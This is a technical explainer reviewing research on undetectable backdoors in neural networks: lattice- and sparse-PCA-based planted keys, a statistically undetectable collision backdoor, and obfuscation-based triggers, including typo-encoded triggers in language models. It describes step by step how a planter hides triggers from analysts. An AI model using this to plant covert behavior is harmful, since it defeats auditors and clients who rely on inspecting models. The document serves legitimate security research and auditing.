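The weights nevertheless contain enough information to identify *s*. An analyst who guessed it would see that the inner products of *K* with all the hidden units were close to a half. In a clean network with 1,200 units, the chance that every inner product falls within 0.1 of a half is about 1 in 10^839. An analyst with unlimited time could try every direction, so this planted behavior is computationally but not statistically undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs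 a different kind of planted behavior that is statistically undetectable.

### An implementation in ordinary Python

The 2022 paper did not include code. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the construction with numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries, and shows that it doesn't require specialized cryptographic software.

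The main network takes 64 input numbers, has 1,200 hidden units, and learns from 6,000 examples. The key changes 10 of the 64 numbers. The planted network was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean network trained on the same data. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of the planted network's answers, while a random fake key reversed 48.9%.

The fake key did as well as a coin flip because a random step of that length moves each feature's phase by an unrelated amount. So someone without the key could also reverse most answers after a few random tries. Bogdanov and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that an efficient procedure without the key can outperform the key holder.

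The real key fell short of the near-certainty in the theorem because the software let each inner product differ from the half by up to 0.1. Across 1,200 features, these errors could outweigh the total that decides the answer. When Collins and colleagues reduced the tolerance to 0.001, the real key reversed 99.8% to 99.9% of answers, and the fake key still reversed about half.

The researchers drew the weights with two programs. The simpler one generates ordinary Gaussian lists and discards those that do not fit the key. At the loose tolerance it kept about one list in five, but at the tight tolerance, with a key of 32 or more coordinates, it would need 10 million to 100 million draws to fill the hidden layer. The other program picks a layer and then a position within it, so it never discards anything.

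Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests on the planted network. Three examined the weights, including one for directions with more variance than random weights should have, and three compared the network's outputs with those of a clean network. None found a significant difference. Versions of the tests on weights and outputs also found none at ten settings, with up to 128 inputs and keys of 5 to 40 coordinates.

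These results are weak evidence that the planted behavior is well hidden. None of the tests looked for layers. The researchers ran the tests on pairs of clean networks and took the lack of alarms as a sign that they had enough power. That comparison can show only that false alarms are rare. To learn whether the tests can catch a planted behavior, the researchers would have had to try them on one known to be detectable.

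Collins and colleagues say that the sizes they used are not cryptographically meaningful, and compare this to factoring, which is hard in general but easy for small numbers. Computers can solve lattice problems in 64 dimensions, so an analyst who knew what to look for could probably find this key. Collins and colleagues also expected detection to become easier as the key covered a larger share of the input, but the 2022 proof implies that it becomes harder, because the proof's guarantee comes from the number of coordinates in the key.

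### A spike in the variance

Goldwasser and colleagues' other white-box construction uses ReLU units, which are common in modern networks. Each unit outputs the inner product of its weights and the input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The clean algorithm draws each unit's weights from N(0, I), averages the units' outputs, and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold.

The planter instead draws the weights from N(0, I + θνν^T), an ordinary Gaussian except that the variance along one direction, ν, is 1 + θ instead of 1. The direction ν has length 1, and only *k* of its *d* entries are nonzero. The key holder triggers the behavior by adding λν to an input, where λ is larger than 1/θ.

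For an input of length 1, the average output in either network is about 0.40. If θ is 1 and the key holder adds 2ν, each inner product has a variance of about 9 instead of 1, which triples the average to 1.20 and can push it over the threshold. This can only change the result from −1 to +1.

The key adds less than this example suggests. On a clean network, adding any list of length 2 raises the average to about 0.89 because it makes the input longer, so the planted spike accounts only for the rest of the increase. If the threshold is near 0.40, where the averages of ordinary inputs lie, almost any step of that length changes a −1 to a +1. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch this proof and say they made no effort to optimize the construction.

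### Sparse PCA and planted cliques

An analyst who wants to find the spike has to solve a problem called sparse PCA detection. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Sparse PCA detection means deciding whether data have a spike along a direction with only a few nonzero entries.

Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the measured variance will be close to 4 in some directions by chance. The spectral test therefore fails to detect a spike that raises the variance to slightly less than 2.

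The analyst could also measure the variance of each input's weights separately. A spike with θ = 1 spread over 100 inputs raises each variance from 1 to 1.01, an increase smaller than the typical sampling error of 0.014. If the same spike is spread over only 10 inputs, each variance rises to 1.1, which the analyst can easily detect.

The planter therefore has to choose θ based on how sparse the key is. The 2022 appendix requires only that θ stay below some constant. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter condition, in which *k* is at most √*d* and θ is much smaller than *k*√(log *d* / *t*), where *t* is the number of samples. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, θ must be well below about 0.3 for a key of 10 entries. A smaller θ also requires a larger trigger. At θ = 0.1, the key holder has to add a vector with more than ten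 times the input's norm, although it still changes only a few of the input's numbers.

The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 20 members. If 60 people chosen at random are then all introduced to one another, they form a group too large to occur by chance. But each of them gains only about 30 acquaintances on top of about 5,000, and that number normally varies by about 50 from person to person. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect such a group if its size is well below the square root of the number of people, which is 100 here. Others have shown how to convert such a network into samples in which a planted group becomes a sparse spike, so a good spike detector would refute the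 conjecture.

This foundation is less secure than the one for CLWE, because the conjecture is about random networks and nobody has shown that it follows from the hardness of a worst-case problem.

### Why the advantage is only o(1)

The lattice assumption rules out any advantage that is more than negligible. For sparse PCA, Choudhary and colleagues assume only that every efficient algorithm's advantage is o(1), meaning that it shrinks toward zero as *d* grows, possibly slowly.

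Requiring the analyst's advantage to be negligible would be too strict, because an analyst can square all the hidden weights and add them up without knowing anything about the key. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, the total in a clean network is about 100 million, and chance typically shifts it by about 14,000. A spike with θ = 0.1 adds 1,000 on average. The best test that uses this total has an advantage of about 0.03.

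On a single network, that is barely better than guessing but not negligible, so this planted behavior counts as detected under the 2022 definition.

### Limits of the white-box constructions

Both constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and then left unchanged. Most networks have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these planted behaviors could survive further training. Eggen and colleagues point out that replacing a layer of a trained network with spiked random weights would break the connection the other layers had learned. Choudhary and colleagues instead add spikes to the trained weights of deeper networks.

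The planter relies on controlling the random numbers used in training, so a planted network would pass even if the client demanded a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The planter could no longer plant anything in this way if the client supplied the random numbers, or if several servers generated them together and at least one was honest. Goldwasser and colleagues note that these remedies help when the client is only buying computing power. They are much harder to apply when the client is paying for the company's expertise and has no standard algorithm to insist on.

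Comparing one application before and after the change reveals the key, as the previous section explained. An analyst with the key can check for planting by taking its inner product with each hidden unit's weights. If every result is close to a whole number plus one half, the analyst has evidence of planting that no honest company could produce by accident. In the ReLU network, the analyst can instead measure the variance of the weights along the key and see the spike.

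The analyst may not need a matched pair. Collins and colleagues suggest that if a system logs its inputs, the same offset could recur across otherwise unrelated entries. The proofs cover an analyst who has the finished network and its training data, but not one who can also watch the key holder use it.

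## Can a planted secret survive an analyst with unlimited computing power?

The pancake weights in the previous section protect the planter only from an analyst who cannot try every direction. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues presented a different kind of planted behavior that does not depend on this limit. If the network is large enough, even an analyst who tries every possible key can do little better than guess whether anyone planted the behavior.

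### Three constraints on the network

The construction needs a network of a particular form.

- **The first layer is random and compresses.** It multiplies the input, a list of *n* numbers, by a matrix *A* and produces *m* numbers, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The training program draws every entry of *A* from the standard Gaussian distribution and then leaves the matrix frozen.
- **The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz.** If two inputs leave the first layer a certain distance apart, the final outputs are at most β times and at least α times that distance apart, for some fixed positive α and β. Training can otherwise do what it likes with these layers.
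- **The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range**, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first constraint is a form of learning over random features. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a random matrix roughly preserves the distances within a data set chosen before the matrix is drawn, so the later layers lose little from the compression. The second constraint holds if the units are leaky ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and shrink negative ones, and no later weight matrix stretches some directions far more than others. It rules out any later layer that compresses, because compression sends some distinct points to the same place.

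Without the third constraint, anyone could do what the key holder does, as *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains. Since *A* has more columns than rows, school algebra gives a nonzero list of numbers *v* with *Av* = 0, and adding *v* to an input leaves the output unchanged. Limiting the size of the numbers does not prevent this, because *v* can be scaled down. Requiring whole numbers does not prevent it either, because *v* can be scaled up until rounding hardly matters. When both restrictions apply, the rounded *v* no longer leaves the output unchanged.

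### What the key does

The key is a list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1. If the key holder submits *x* + *z* instead of an input *x*, the network gives almost the same output, because *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* and the planter has made *Az* almost zero. Two different inputs with almost the same output are called a collision.

This planted behavior keeps the network's answer the same when it should change, whereas those in the earlier sections change the answer when the input barely changes. The key holder can also add *z* many times, which covers an image in visible static but hardly changes the output. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such pairs of inputs could cause missed or false matches in sensitive systems. But the key holder controls only this one direction, and cannot use it to turn an arbitrary refusal into an approval. The researchers leave open whether stronger forms of control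 are possible.

### Choosing the key first

An honest developer draws *A* and never thinks about *z*. The planter works in the opposite order.

1. The planter picks each entry of *z* by a coin flip.
2. For each row of the matrix, the planter draws a target *b* from the bell curve that honest inner products with *z* follow, but accepts only values in a tiny window around zero.
3. The planter draws an ordinary Gaussian row *g* and corrects it so that its inner product with *z* is exactly *b*:

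   *a* = *g* + ((*b* − ⟨*g*, *z*⟩) / *n*) *z*

4. The planter trains the remaining layers exactly as the honest algorithm would.

Let *n* be 10,000 and *m* be 100, and let the window extend 2√*n* / 2^(*n*/*m*) on either side of zero. The inner product with *z* is typically about 100 in magnitude for an honest row, but less than 1.6 × 10^−28 for a planted one. Because the planter spreads the correction over 10,000 weights, each changes by only about 0.01, while the weights themselves are typically about 1 in magnitude.

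The planter could also redraw each whole row until it fell in the window, but this would take about 10^30 draws per row.

### Why the matrix looks honest

The planted matrix is an ordinary Gaussian matrix on which the planter has imposed one condition, that it nearly cancels *z*. This condition leaves a trace even though *z* is random, because some matrices nearly cancel more lists like *z* than others do, and planting makes those matrices more likely.

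Call any list of +1s and −1s that lands in the window for every row of *A* a working key for *A*. The sampler in effect picks a matrix and a working key together, so a matrix with twice as many working keys is twice as likely to come out. If *N*(*A*) is the number of working keys, then

probability density of *A* when planted = (honest density of *A*) × *N*(*A*) / (average of *N*)

If every matrix had the same number of working keys, planted and honest matrices would have exactly the same distribution. Some older cryptographic schemes have this symmetry. Neural networks compute with real numbers and lack it, so Bogdanov and colleagues had to prove that *N*, the number of working keys, varies little from matrix to matrix.

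In the example, there are 2^10,000 possible lists, and each works for an honest matrix with probability of about (1.6 / 2^100)^100. Multiplying the two gives an average of about 2 × 10^20 working keys per honest matrix. Without the factor of 2 in the window, the average would be about 10^−10, and almost every honest matrix would have no working keys.

The researchers then bound the average of *N*². With the sizes above, their inequalities put the standard deviation of *N* at no more than about 19% of its average. Most of the variation comes from pairs of lists that are almost at right angles to each other. The results for two such lists are only faintly correlated, but there are an enormous number of these pairs.

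The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest advantage any distinguisher can have, even with unlimited computing power. Here the distance is half the average relative deviation of *N*, so the 19% bound keeps it below 0.1. The later layers don't increase it, because the planter and the honest developer train them the same way.

### A small advantage remains

The sum of the squared weights gives a slight hint here, as it did of the spike in the previous section's ReLU network. The correction removes almost all of each row's component along *z*, which lowers the sum by about 1 per row, or 100 over the whole matrix. Without the correction, the sum averages one million and typically varies by about 1,400 by chance, so the best test based on it has an advantage of about 0.03.

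Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a test of this kind always has an advantage of at least order √(*m*/*n*), and that no test can beat this by more than a logarithmic factor. An analyst could increase the advantage by testing many independently planted networks.

They therefore use "statistically undetectable" in a looser sense than in the first section, requiring only that the analyst's advantage be o(1), as in the sparse PCA result. Unlike that result, this limit on the analyst holds without a hardness assumption.

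### Why nobody else can find a working key

The hardness assumption enters in the other half of the result, which is that outsiders cannot produce collisions. Working keys exist, but the best efficient algorithms do not come close to finding one. For *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, and with constants dropped, the entries of *Az* have these sizes:

| How someone obtains *z* | Size of the entries of *Az* |
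|---|---|
| Picks it at random | 100 |
| Runs the best known efficient algorithm on *A* | 10 |
| Would have to solve worst-case lattice problems | below 1 |
| Picks it before drawing *A* | 10^−28 |

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved the central hardness result. They use Gaussian noise to turn any lattice into a random-looking matrix. A good enough solution for that matrix then yields a lattice vector shorter than the ones they started with. Repeating this would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) extended the hardness from lists of +1s and −1s to lists of bounded whole numbers, and so to the difference between any two allowed inputs.

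The arrangement of the solutions also gives a searcher little help. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (2021), Abbe, Li and Sly proved that, for matrices of +1s and −1s in which *m* is a fixed fraction of *n*, a typical solution is isolated. Reaching any other solution requires changing at least a fixed fraction of its entries, so a searcher can't usually get from one solution to another by small steps. This does not prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm might find atypical solutions.

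Suppose an efficient procedure finds two inputs with almost the same output. By the second constraint on the network, the later layers shrink distances by at most the factor α, so the inputs must already have been close after the first layer. Subtracting one input from the other then gives a list of bounded whole numbers that *A* sends almost to zero, and finding such a list is the hard problem.

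One gap remains, because the assumption concerns honest matrices and the procedure searches a planted one. A distance below 0.1 is not enough to close it, since a procedure could still succeed on 5% of planted matrices and on no honest ones. The bound on the average of *N*² is stronger. In the example, it implies that a procedure that succeeds on planted matrices with probability *p* must succeed on honest ones with probability at least about *p*²/1.04, which is not negligible if *p* is not negligible.

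### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure what the key is worth by a ratio they call backdoor strength:

strength = (smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance that the key holder ever gets)

The outsider may choose any pair of inputs, while the key holder has to start from whatever input is given. If the strength is above 1, the key lets its holder do something that no efficient outsider can do.

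The main result, Theorem 7 in the paper, covers every efficient training algorithm that respects the three constraints. The planter can modify the algorithm so that the total variation distance is about √(*m*/*n*) and the strength is at least about

2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · *D*)

where *D* is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio β/α. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. For *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, they give a distance of about 0.1 and, if the later layers distort nothing, a strength of about 2^100 / 1000, or 10^27.

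This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. A leaky ReLU usually multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can distort distances by a factor of 100. Ten layers can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 10^20, to about 10^7. With fourteen layers, the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee of the key's strength.

The theorem also assumes that the computer stores as many digits of each weight as necessary. Machine learning programs often use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Rounding the weights to that precision would add an error of a few millionths to every inner product and cut the strength to between 10^4 and 10^5. The rounding would not make the planting easier to detect, as long as the honest developer rounds too.

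Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their 2022 networks were undetectable but did not analyze whether an outsider could match the key holder. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the CLWE-based construction with pancake weights has a strength below 1, so someone without the key can efficiently produce better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. The undetectability proof still holds, but a customer of the dishonest bank contractor would have no reason to pay for the profile-cleaning service.

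### Clothing images and small matrices

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the construction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained a network to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar pictures, rather than classify the pictures directly, because a classifier would need a compressing layer to output ten categories. The frozen first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

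The researchers then added a scaled-up *z* to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered boot's embedding was much closer to the original's than another random ankle boot's was. To keep the altered pixels within the valid range, they had to make all the pictures grayer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%.

The experiment shows that the key works but gives no evidence that the planting was hidden. The theorem needs *n* to be much larger than *m*, and here *n*/*m* is only about 3. The formulas give a strength of about 0.02 and a distance of about 0.57. If the planter makes *Az* tiny anyway, the sum of the squared weights alone gives an analyst an advantage of about 0.16. The researchers left the actual distance for their settings to future work.

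A second experiment tested whether outsiders could find the key in a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The best result from three search methods was 200 million to 400 million times worse than the planted key. A fourth method, the standard lattice algorithm LLL, failed to find keys on matrices with up to 50 inputs as long as the window was not too narrow. Bogdanov and colleagues expected rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger matrices, but an analyst could run it with more digits of precision. Tests of four methods on matrices this small are weak evidence about what a specialist in lattice algorithms could do.

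The window in the second experiment was also far too narrow for the statistical guarantee. An honest matrix of that size would contain such a key with probability less than 1 in 10^60, so an analyst with unlimited time could find the key and be certain that it was planted. The researchers think it plausible that efficient analysts still couldn't tell the planted matrix from an honest one, but they have no proof.

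### Honest networks contain the same keys

When the guarantee holds, the average honest network in the running example has about 2 × 10^20 working keys. Any of them would produce collisions on every input, just as the planter's does. The honest developer did not build them in, and nobody with ordinary computing power can find them. The planter's network has about as many, and the planter's only advantage is knowing one of them.

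Cryptographers have long worked with secrets of this kind. A hash function compresses long messages into short codes, so some pairs of messages must share a code. The function is secure as long as nobody can produce such a pair, called a collision. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2006) points out that for any fixed hash function, there is a fast program that prints a collision, because the program could have one written into it. However, no human knows which program it is. A fast program with the answer written into it also exists for any fixed matrix *A*, which is why the hardness assumption is about matrices drawn afresh at random.

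A secret like this has already caused trouble outside machine learning, in Dual EC, a random number generator adopted by the American standards agency NIST. The generator used two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson noted in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that some number *e* must satisfy *eQ* = *P*. Anyone who knew *e* could work out the generator's internal state from its output. The number existed no matter how NIST had obtained the points, and the standard did not explain where *Q* came from.

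No amount of computing applied to *P* and *Q* could have settled whether anyone knew *e*. *The strange story of “Extended Random”* recounts how documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 effectively confirmed the suspicion, and how NIST withdrew the standard.

### What is left to recover

An analyst with unlimited computing power can try all 2^10,000 lists on the finished network in the running example and write down every working key. Adding any one of these keys to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. By any test that involves running the network, the analyst has recovered a hidden rule and can elicit it at will.

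The analyst still can't tell whether anyone planted it. The only evidence in the weights is the number of working keys, which is rarely far from the average in either planted or clean networks. If the analyst started with a 50% probability that the network was planted, counting the keys would typically leave that probability between 45% and 55%.

Even if someone then tells the analyst that the network is planted, the analyst cannot identify the planter's key, because the sampler was equally likely to have started from any key on the list. A guess would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of being right.

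The result of a blinded extraction challenge built on this network would therefore depend on how the organizers scored it. If they accepted any working key, the unlimited analyst would pass, but would also pass on a clean network. If they insisted on their own key, the analyst would fail despite knowing everything about the network. If they asked only whether the network was planted, the analyst would be right at most about 55% of the time.

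The first section's argument that undetectability limits recovery requires that the analyst can check an answer and that clean networks fail the same check. Here clean networks pass it, so the argument does not apply. An efficient analyst cannot find a working key because the search is too hard, and it is equally hard on a clean network.

The two networks differ in how they were made. For the planted one, someone chose *z* before drawing *A*. The planter can prove this by publishing *z*, since no outsider could have found it efficiently, and anyone can check it with two queries, one on *z* and one on an input of all zeros. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest developers could use the method to show that they trained a network. However, anyone who sees *z*, or sees a single input before and after the change, has the key. The researchers propose zero-knowledge proofs, which convince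 a checker that someone knows a secret without revealing it, so that a developer could prove ownership repeatedly.

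## Can the workings of any network be scrambled beyond recovery?

The pancake weights and the compressing matrix both depend on a layer of random weights that training does not change. With obfuscation, the planter could avoid that restriction by putting any rule into any network and then rewriting the network so that it gave the same answers but nobody could read the rule. Cryptographers have known since 2001 that no method can do this perfectly for every program. A weaker kind of obfuscation is possible under standard assumptions, and it is strong enough to hide a planted behavior.

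### Perfect obfuscation is impossible

Perfect obfuscation would scramble a program's code so that an efficient analyst could learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. White-box access would then be no better than black-box access, and the signature backdoor would be hidden even from someone who reads the weights.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first version 2001) that some programs reveal more than their answers do, however their code is scrambled. The proof starts with two small programs that share two secret random *k*-bit strings, α and β.

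- Program C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros for any other input.
- Program D takes the code of another program as its input. It runs that code on α and outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only query the programs has to guess a secret string to get anything except zeros. At *k* = 128, that is as hopeless as guessing the checksum's secret string, so to them C looks like a program that always outputs zeros.

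Someone who has the code of C can give it to D, and D outputs 1. If C were the program that always outputs zeros, D would output 0. Scrambling C makes no difference, because the scrambled version must still output β on input α. The code therefore reveals a fact that queries do not. Barak and colleagues then join C and D into a single program, with one extra input bit that selects which of them to run.

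A circuit has a fixed input size, so the scrambled version of C might be too long for D to read. The solution is to redesign D so that it can test a program larger than its input.

For some families of programs, anyone who has a working version, however scrambled, can efficiently reconstruct the original source code, even though running the program on chosen inputs reveals almost nothing about it. This remains true if the obfuscator has unlimited time or makes occasional mistakes. If factoring large numbers is hard, it also applies to circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. These circuits are simple neural networks, so limiting the number of layers in a network does not make perfect obfuscation possible.

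This result gives an analyst little help in recovering a hidden rule. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived. It shows that certain functions leak information in every implementation, but a particular hidden rule may not be among them, and the planter can choose a different function.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator meets this definition if, for any two circuits of the same size that give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

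For example, one loan program might refuse applicants who earn less than $20,000 or owe more than $50,000. Another might approve applicants who earn at least $20,000 and owe at most $50,000. The programs make identical decisions, so their scrambled versions must look alike, and an analyst can't tell which one the company wrote. The definition gives no guarantee for two programs that disagree on even one input.

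With unlimited time, this kind of obfuscation is easy. The obfuscator lists all circuits of the original's size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. The result depends only on the function and the size, not on how the programmer wrote the original. But the search would take impractically long for a circuit of any interesting size.

Barak and colleagues didn't know whether an efficient version existed. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. Those assumptions are still unproved, like the others in this field.

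An obfuscator that runs in polynomial time, and so counts as efficient, may still be far too slow for a network with billions of weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, which builds on iO, calls its constructions "purely theoretical" and leaves practical versions, using less rigorous kinds of obfuscation, to future work.

### As good as any other method

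Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient iO obfuscator is at least as good as any other method, even though the definition of iO doesn't require the scrambled code to hide anything in particular.

Suppose a rival method turns a network *N* into a scrambled network *R*, which is usually larger. If we pad *N* with idle parts until it is the same size as *R*, the two networks still compute the same function, so their iO versions are indistinguishable. Anyone who holds *R* can run the iO program on it, so an efficient analyst could learn from *R* anything they could learn from the iO version of the padded *N*.

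Since *R* can be any equivalent network of that size, anything that can be learned from the scrambled network can also be learned from every equivalent network of similar size. Shafi Goldwasser, who worked on the 2022 constructions, and Guy Rothblum named this property best-possible obfuscation.

After scrambling, an analyst can no longer recover the internal structure that training produced. A tool might have found a group of units in the original network that detects a particular word, but another network can compute the same answers without such a group, so the scrambled version will not reveal it.

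Anyone who can run a scrambled network can still see its output for any input they try. If the network's hidden rule is a decision tree over ten yes-or-no fields, an analyst can run the network on all 1,024 combinations and write down the complete table. No obfuscation can prevent this, because the scrambled network must give the same answers as the original.

### From a network to a circuit and back

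*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to plant a behavior in a network of any depth, trained by any method. The honest developer and the planter follow the same procedure, except that only the planter carries out step 3.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Convert it into a Boolean circuit, which computes with zeros and ones. The conversion keeps a fixed number of binary digits of each input.
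3. Add a check to the circuit that replaces its answer with one the planter has chosen whenever the input contains a trigger.
4. Scramble the circuit with iO.
5. Convert the scrambled circuit back into a neural network.

The conversions in steps 2 and 5 lose little accuracy. Suppose the network's output changes by at most 100 times as much as its input. If the conversion keeps 24 binary digits per input, the circuit's output differs from the original network's by less than 0.00001.

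The trigger sits in the last few binary digits of each pixel. In a 784-pixel image, the planter could use the first 16 digits for the content and the last 8 for the trigger. This gives the trigger 6,272 bits, and filling them changes each pixel by less than 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An input must pass both parts of the added check. The first verifies a digital signature on the content, as in the signature backdoor, so that someone who sees triggers can't make new ones. The second uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The planter picks a secret seed *s*, stores the generator's output *G*(*s*) in the circuit, and has the circuit check whether part of the input is a seed that produces the stored string.

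### How a random string hides the check

Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the generator's output has 256. If the planter replaces the string stored in the circuit with 256 truly random bits, no efficient analyst can notice the difference, by the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

In this imaginary circuit, the check almost certainly never passes. There are 2^128 possible seeds but 2^256 possible strings, so the probability that a random string comes from some seed is at most 3 in 10^39. If the check never passes, the circuit computes exactly the same function as the honest circuit, so their iO versions are indistinguishable.

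An efficient analyst can't distinguish the planted circuit from the imaginary one, or the imaginary one from the honest one. The analyst therefore can't distinguish planted from honest, even with every weight of the final network. The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) covers only circuits of the same size, so the honest circuit needs enough idle gates to match the size of the check.

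A simpler design would store a puzzle in the circuit, such as a large logical formula that only the planter knows how to satisfy. According to the paper, a puzzle that is hard in the worst case isn't enough, because a fast program could have the solution to any one formula written into it, as with Rogaway's hash collisions. The planter needs puzzles that are hard when drawn at random, which the generator provides.

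The paper also claims that an unobfuscated network would expose the secret signing key and so let others copy the trigger. That appears to be a mistake, because the circuit the paper defines contains only the verification key. Obfuscation hides the existence of the check, and the signature would protect against copying even without obfuscation.

### Typos as triggers

The version for language models hides the trigger by steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another, because text has no last digits to alter. In the paper's example, a standard spelling stands for 0 and a common typo stands for 1. A 128-bit seed would require a prompt with 128 words that could each contain a typo.

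The planter builds a circuit that contains an honest language model and a malicious one. The circuit reads the hidden bits in every prompt and runs the malicious model only if those bits are a seed that produces the stored string. The proof of undetectability is the same as before.

This version is weaker in two ways. It leaves out the signature, so anyone who decodes the seed from a single triggered prompt can hide it in other prompts. The theorem also assumes that a suitable steganography method exists. The formal definition requires only that the circuit can read the hidden bits back, not that the altered prompt still makes sense.

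Simple countermeasures would disable both versions, as the paper acknowledges. Adding a little noise to an image destroys its last digits, and a second language model could correct the typos before the prompt reaches the first. These measures disable the planted behavior without detecting it, as rounding the loan amounts does in the bank example. The researchers expect that a planter could modify the trigger to survive a particular countermeasure, but they do not construct one.

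### The honest network must be obfuscated too

The theorem compares the planted network with an honest network that has also been through the obfuscator. Among ordinary trained networks, the planted network would stand out immediately, as would the obfuscated models of Moitra, Mossel and Sandon. A later section discusses whether training produces anything partly like obfuscation.

The researchers argue that an honest company might have good reasons to obfuscate a model. Customers could run the model on their own computers without seeing how it works, and private training data would be harder to extract from the weights. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office in a form that computers can run but people can hardly read.

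The argument shows that such a company is conceivable, but the paper notes that developers of large language models usually protect their best models by keeping the weights private. A bank that receives an obfuscated network today would have good reason to ask why. It could also require the contractor to deliver the network in the form training produced, and the theorem would then not protect the planter.

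The organizers of a blinded extraction challenge choose the clean reference. If they obfuscate every network, with or without planted behavior, the theorem fully applies, and an efficient analyst could neither tell which networks contain a check nor recover the secret seed. Testing a candidate seed would be easy, because the stored string makes one part of the rule precise, but the analyst would have no efficient way to find the seed in the scrambled code.

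### A hidden rule that governs every input

The following example shows that a rule can be impossible to recover even when it decides every answer the network gives. All the planted behaviors so far appear only on rare inputs, so analysts might fail to recover them only because they never see the rule in action.

It uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a key and an input and returns an output. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones, even after choosing any number of inputs. Suppose the organizers choose a public function *F* and a secret 128-bit key *K*, and build a network that labels each input "yes" or "no" according to *F*(*K*, *x*).

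The rule is "Apply *F* with key *K*," and its description could fit on a page. An analyst can run the network on any input and always gets a correct label.

Querying the network still does not reveal the rule. An analyst with a million labeled examples can predict the label of a new input no better than a coin flip, so the expected score under *Pando*'s protocol is 45 out of 90.

By contrast, an analyst can easily detect that something strange decides the network's answers. An ordinary classifier usually gives the same label to two almost identical inputs, while this network gives them different labels about half the time. The analyst can also check any proposed key quickly, because a wrong key would match the network on 100 test inputs with a probability of about 1 in 10^30. But there are 2^128 keys, and the analyst cannot tell from the answers which to try.

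### The key stays hidden in scrambled code

If the organizers write *K* into the weights in readable form, an analyst can find it there. If they scramble the network with iO, whether *K* stays hidden depends on *F*. Barak and colleagues constructed contrived pseudorandom functions for which queries reveal nothing, but anyone who has a program that computes the function can recover its key, however scrambled the program is. An analyst could therefore recover the rule from any network that computes one of these functions.

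For other pseudorandom functions, iO provably hides the key. The proof uses puncturable functions, which let the organizers make a reduced key from *K* that gives the correct label for every input except one, *x*\*. Someone with the reduced key can't guess the label of *x*\* better than chance.

Suppose an efficient method could extract *K* from the scrambled network. Someone with only the reduced key could then use that method to find the missing label.

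1. They guess a label for *x*\* and build a circuit that answers with the guess on *x*\* and uses the reduced key on every other input.
2. They scramble the circuit with iO and run the extraction method on the result.
3. They check that the key it returns agrees with the reduced key on many test inputs, and that it gives *x*\* the label they guessed.

If the guess is right, the circuit computes the same function as the original network. Once idle gates make the two the same size, their scrambled versions are indistinguishable, so the method returns *K* about as often as it does from the original, and *K* passes the check. If the guess is wrong, *K* fails because it gives *x*\* the other label, and no other key passes either, as long as different keys give visibly different labels. The check therefore reveals the missing label more often than chance would. This contradicts the definition of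 a punctured function, so no efficient method can extract *K*.

The analyst can keep a copy of the network and use it to label any input correctly, so in one sense they have the whole rule, but they can't turn it into the page-long description. Analysts will all get perfect scores without understanding the rule if the organizers let them run the network while answering test questions, but they will all fail if the organizers ask for the key.

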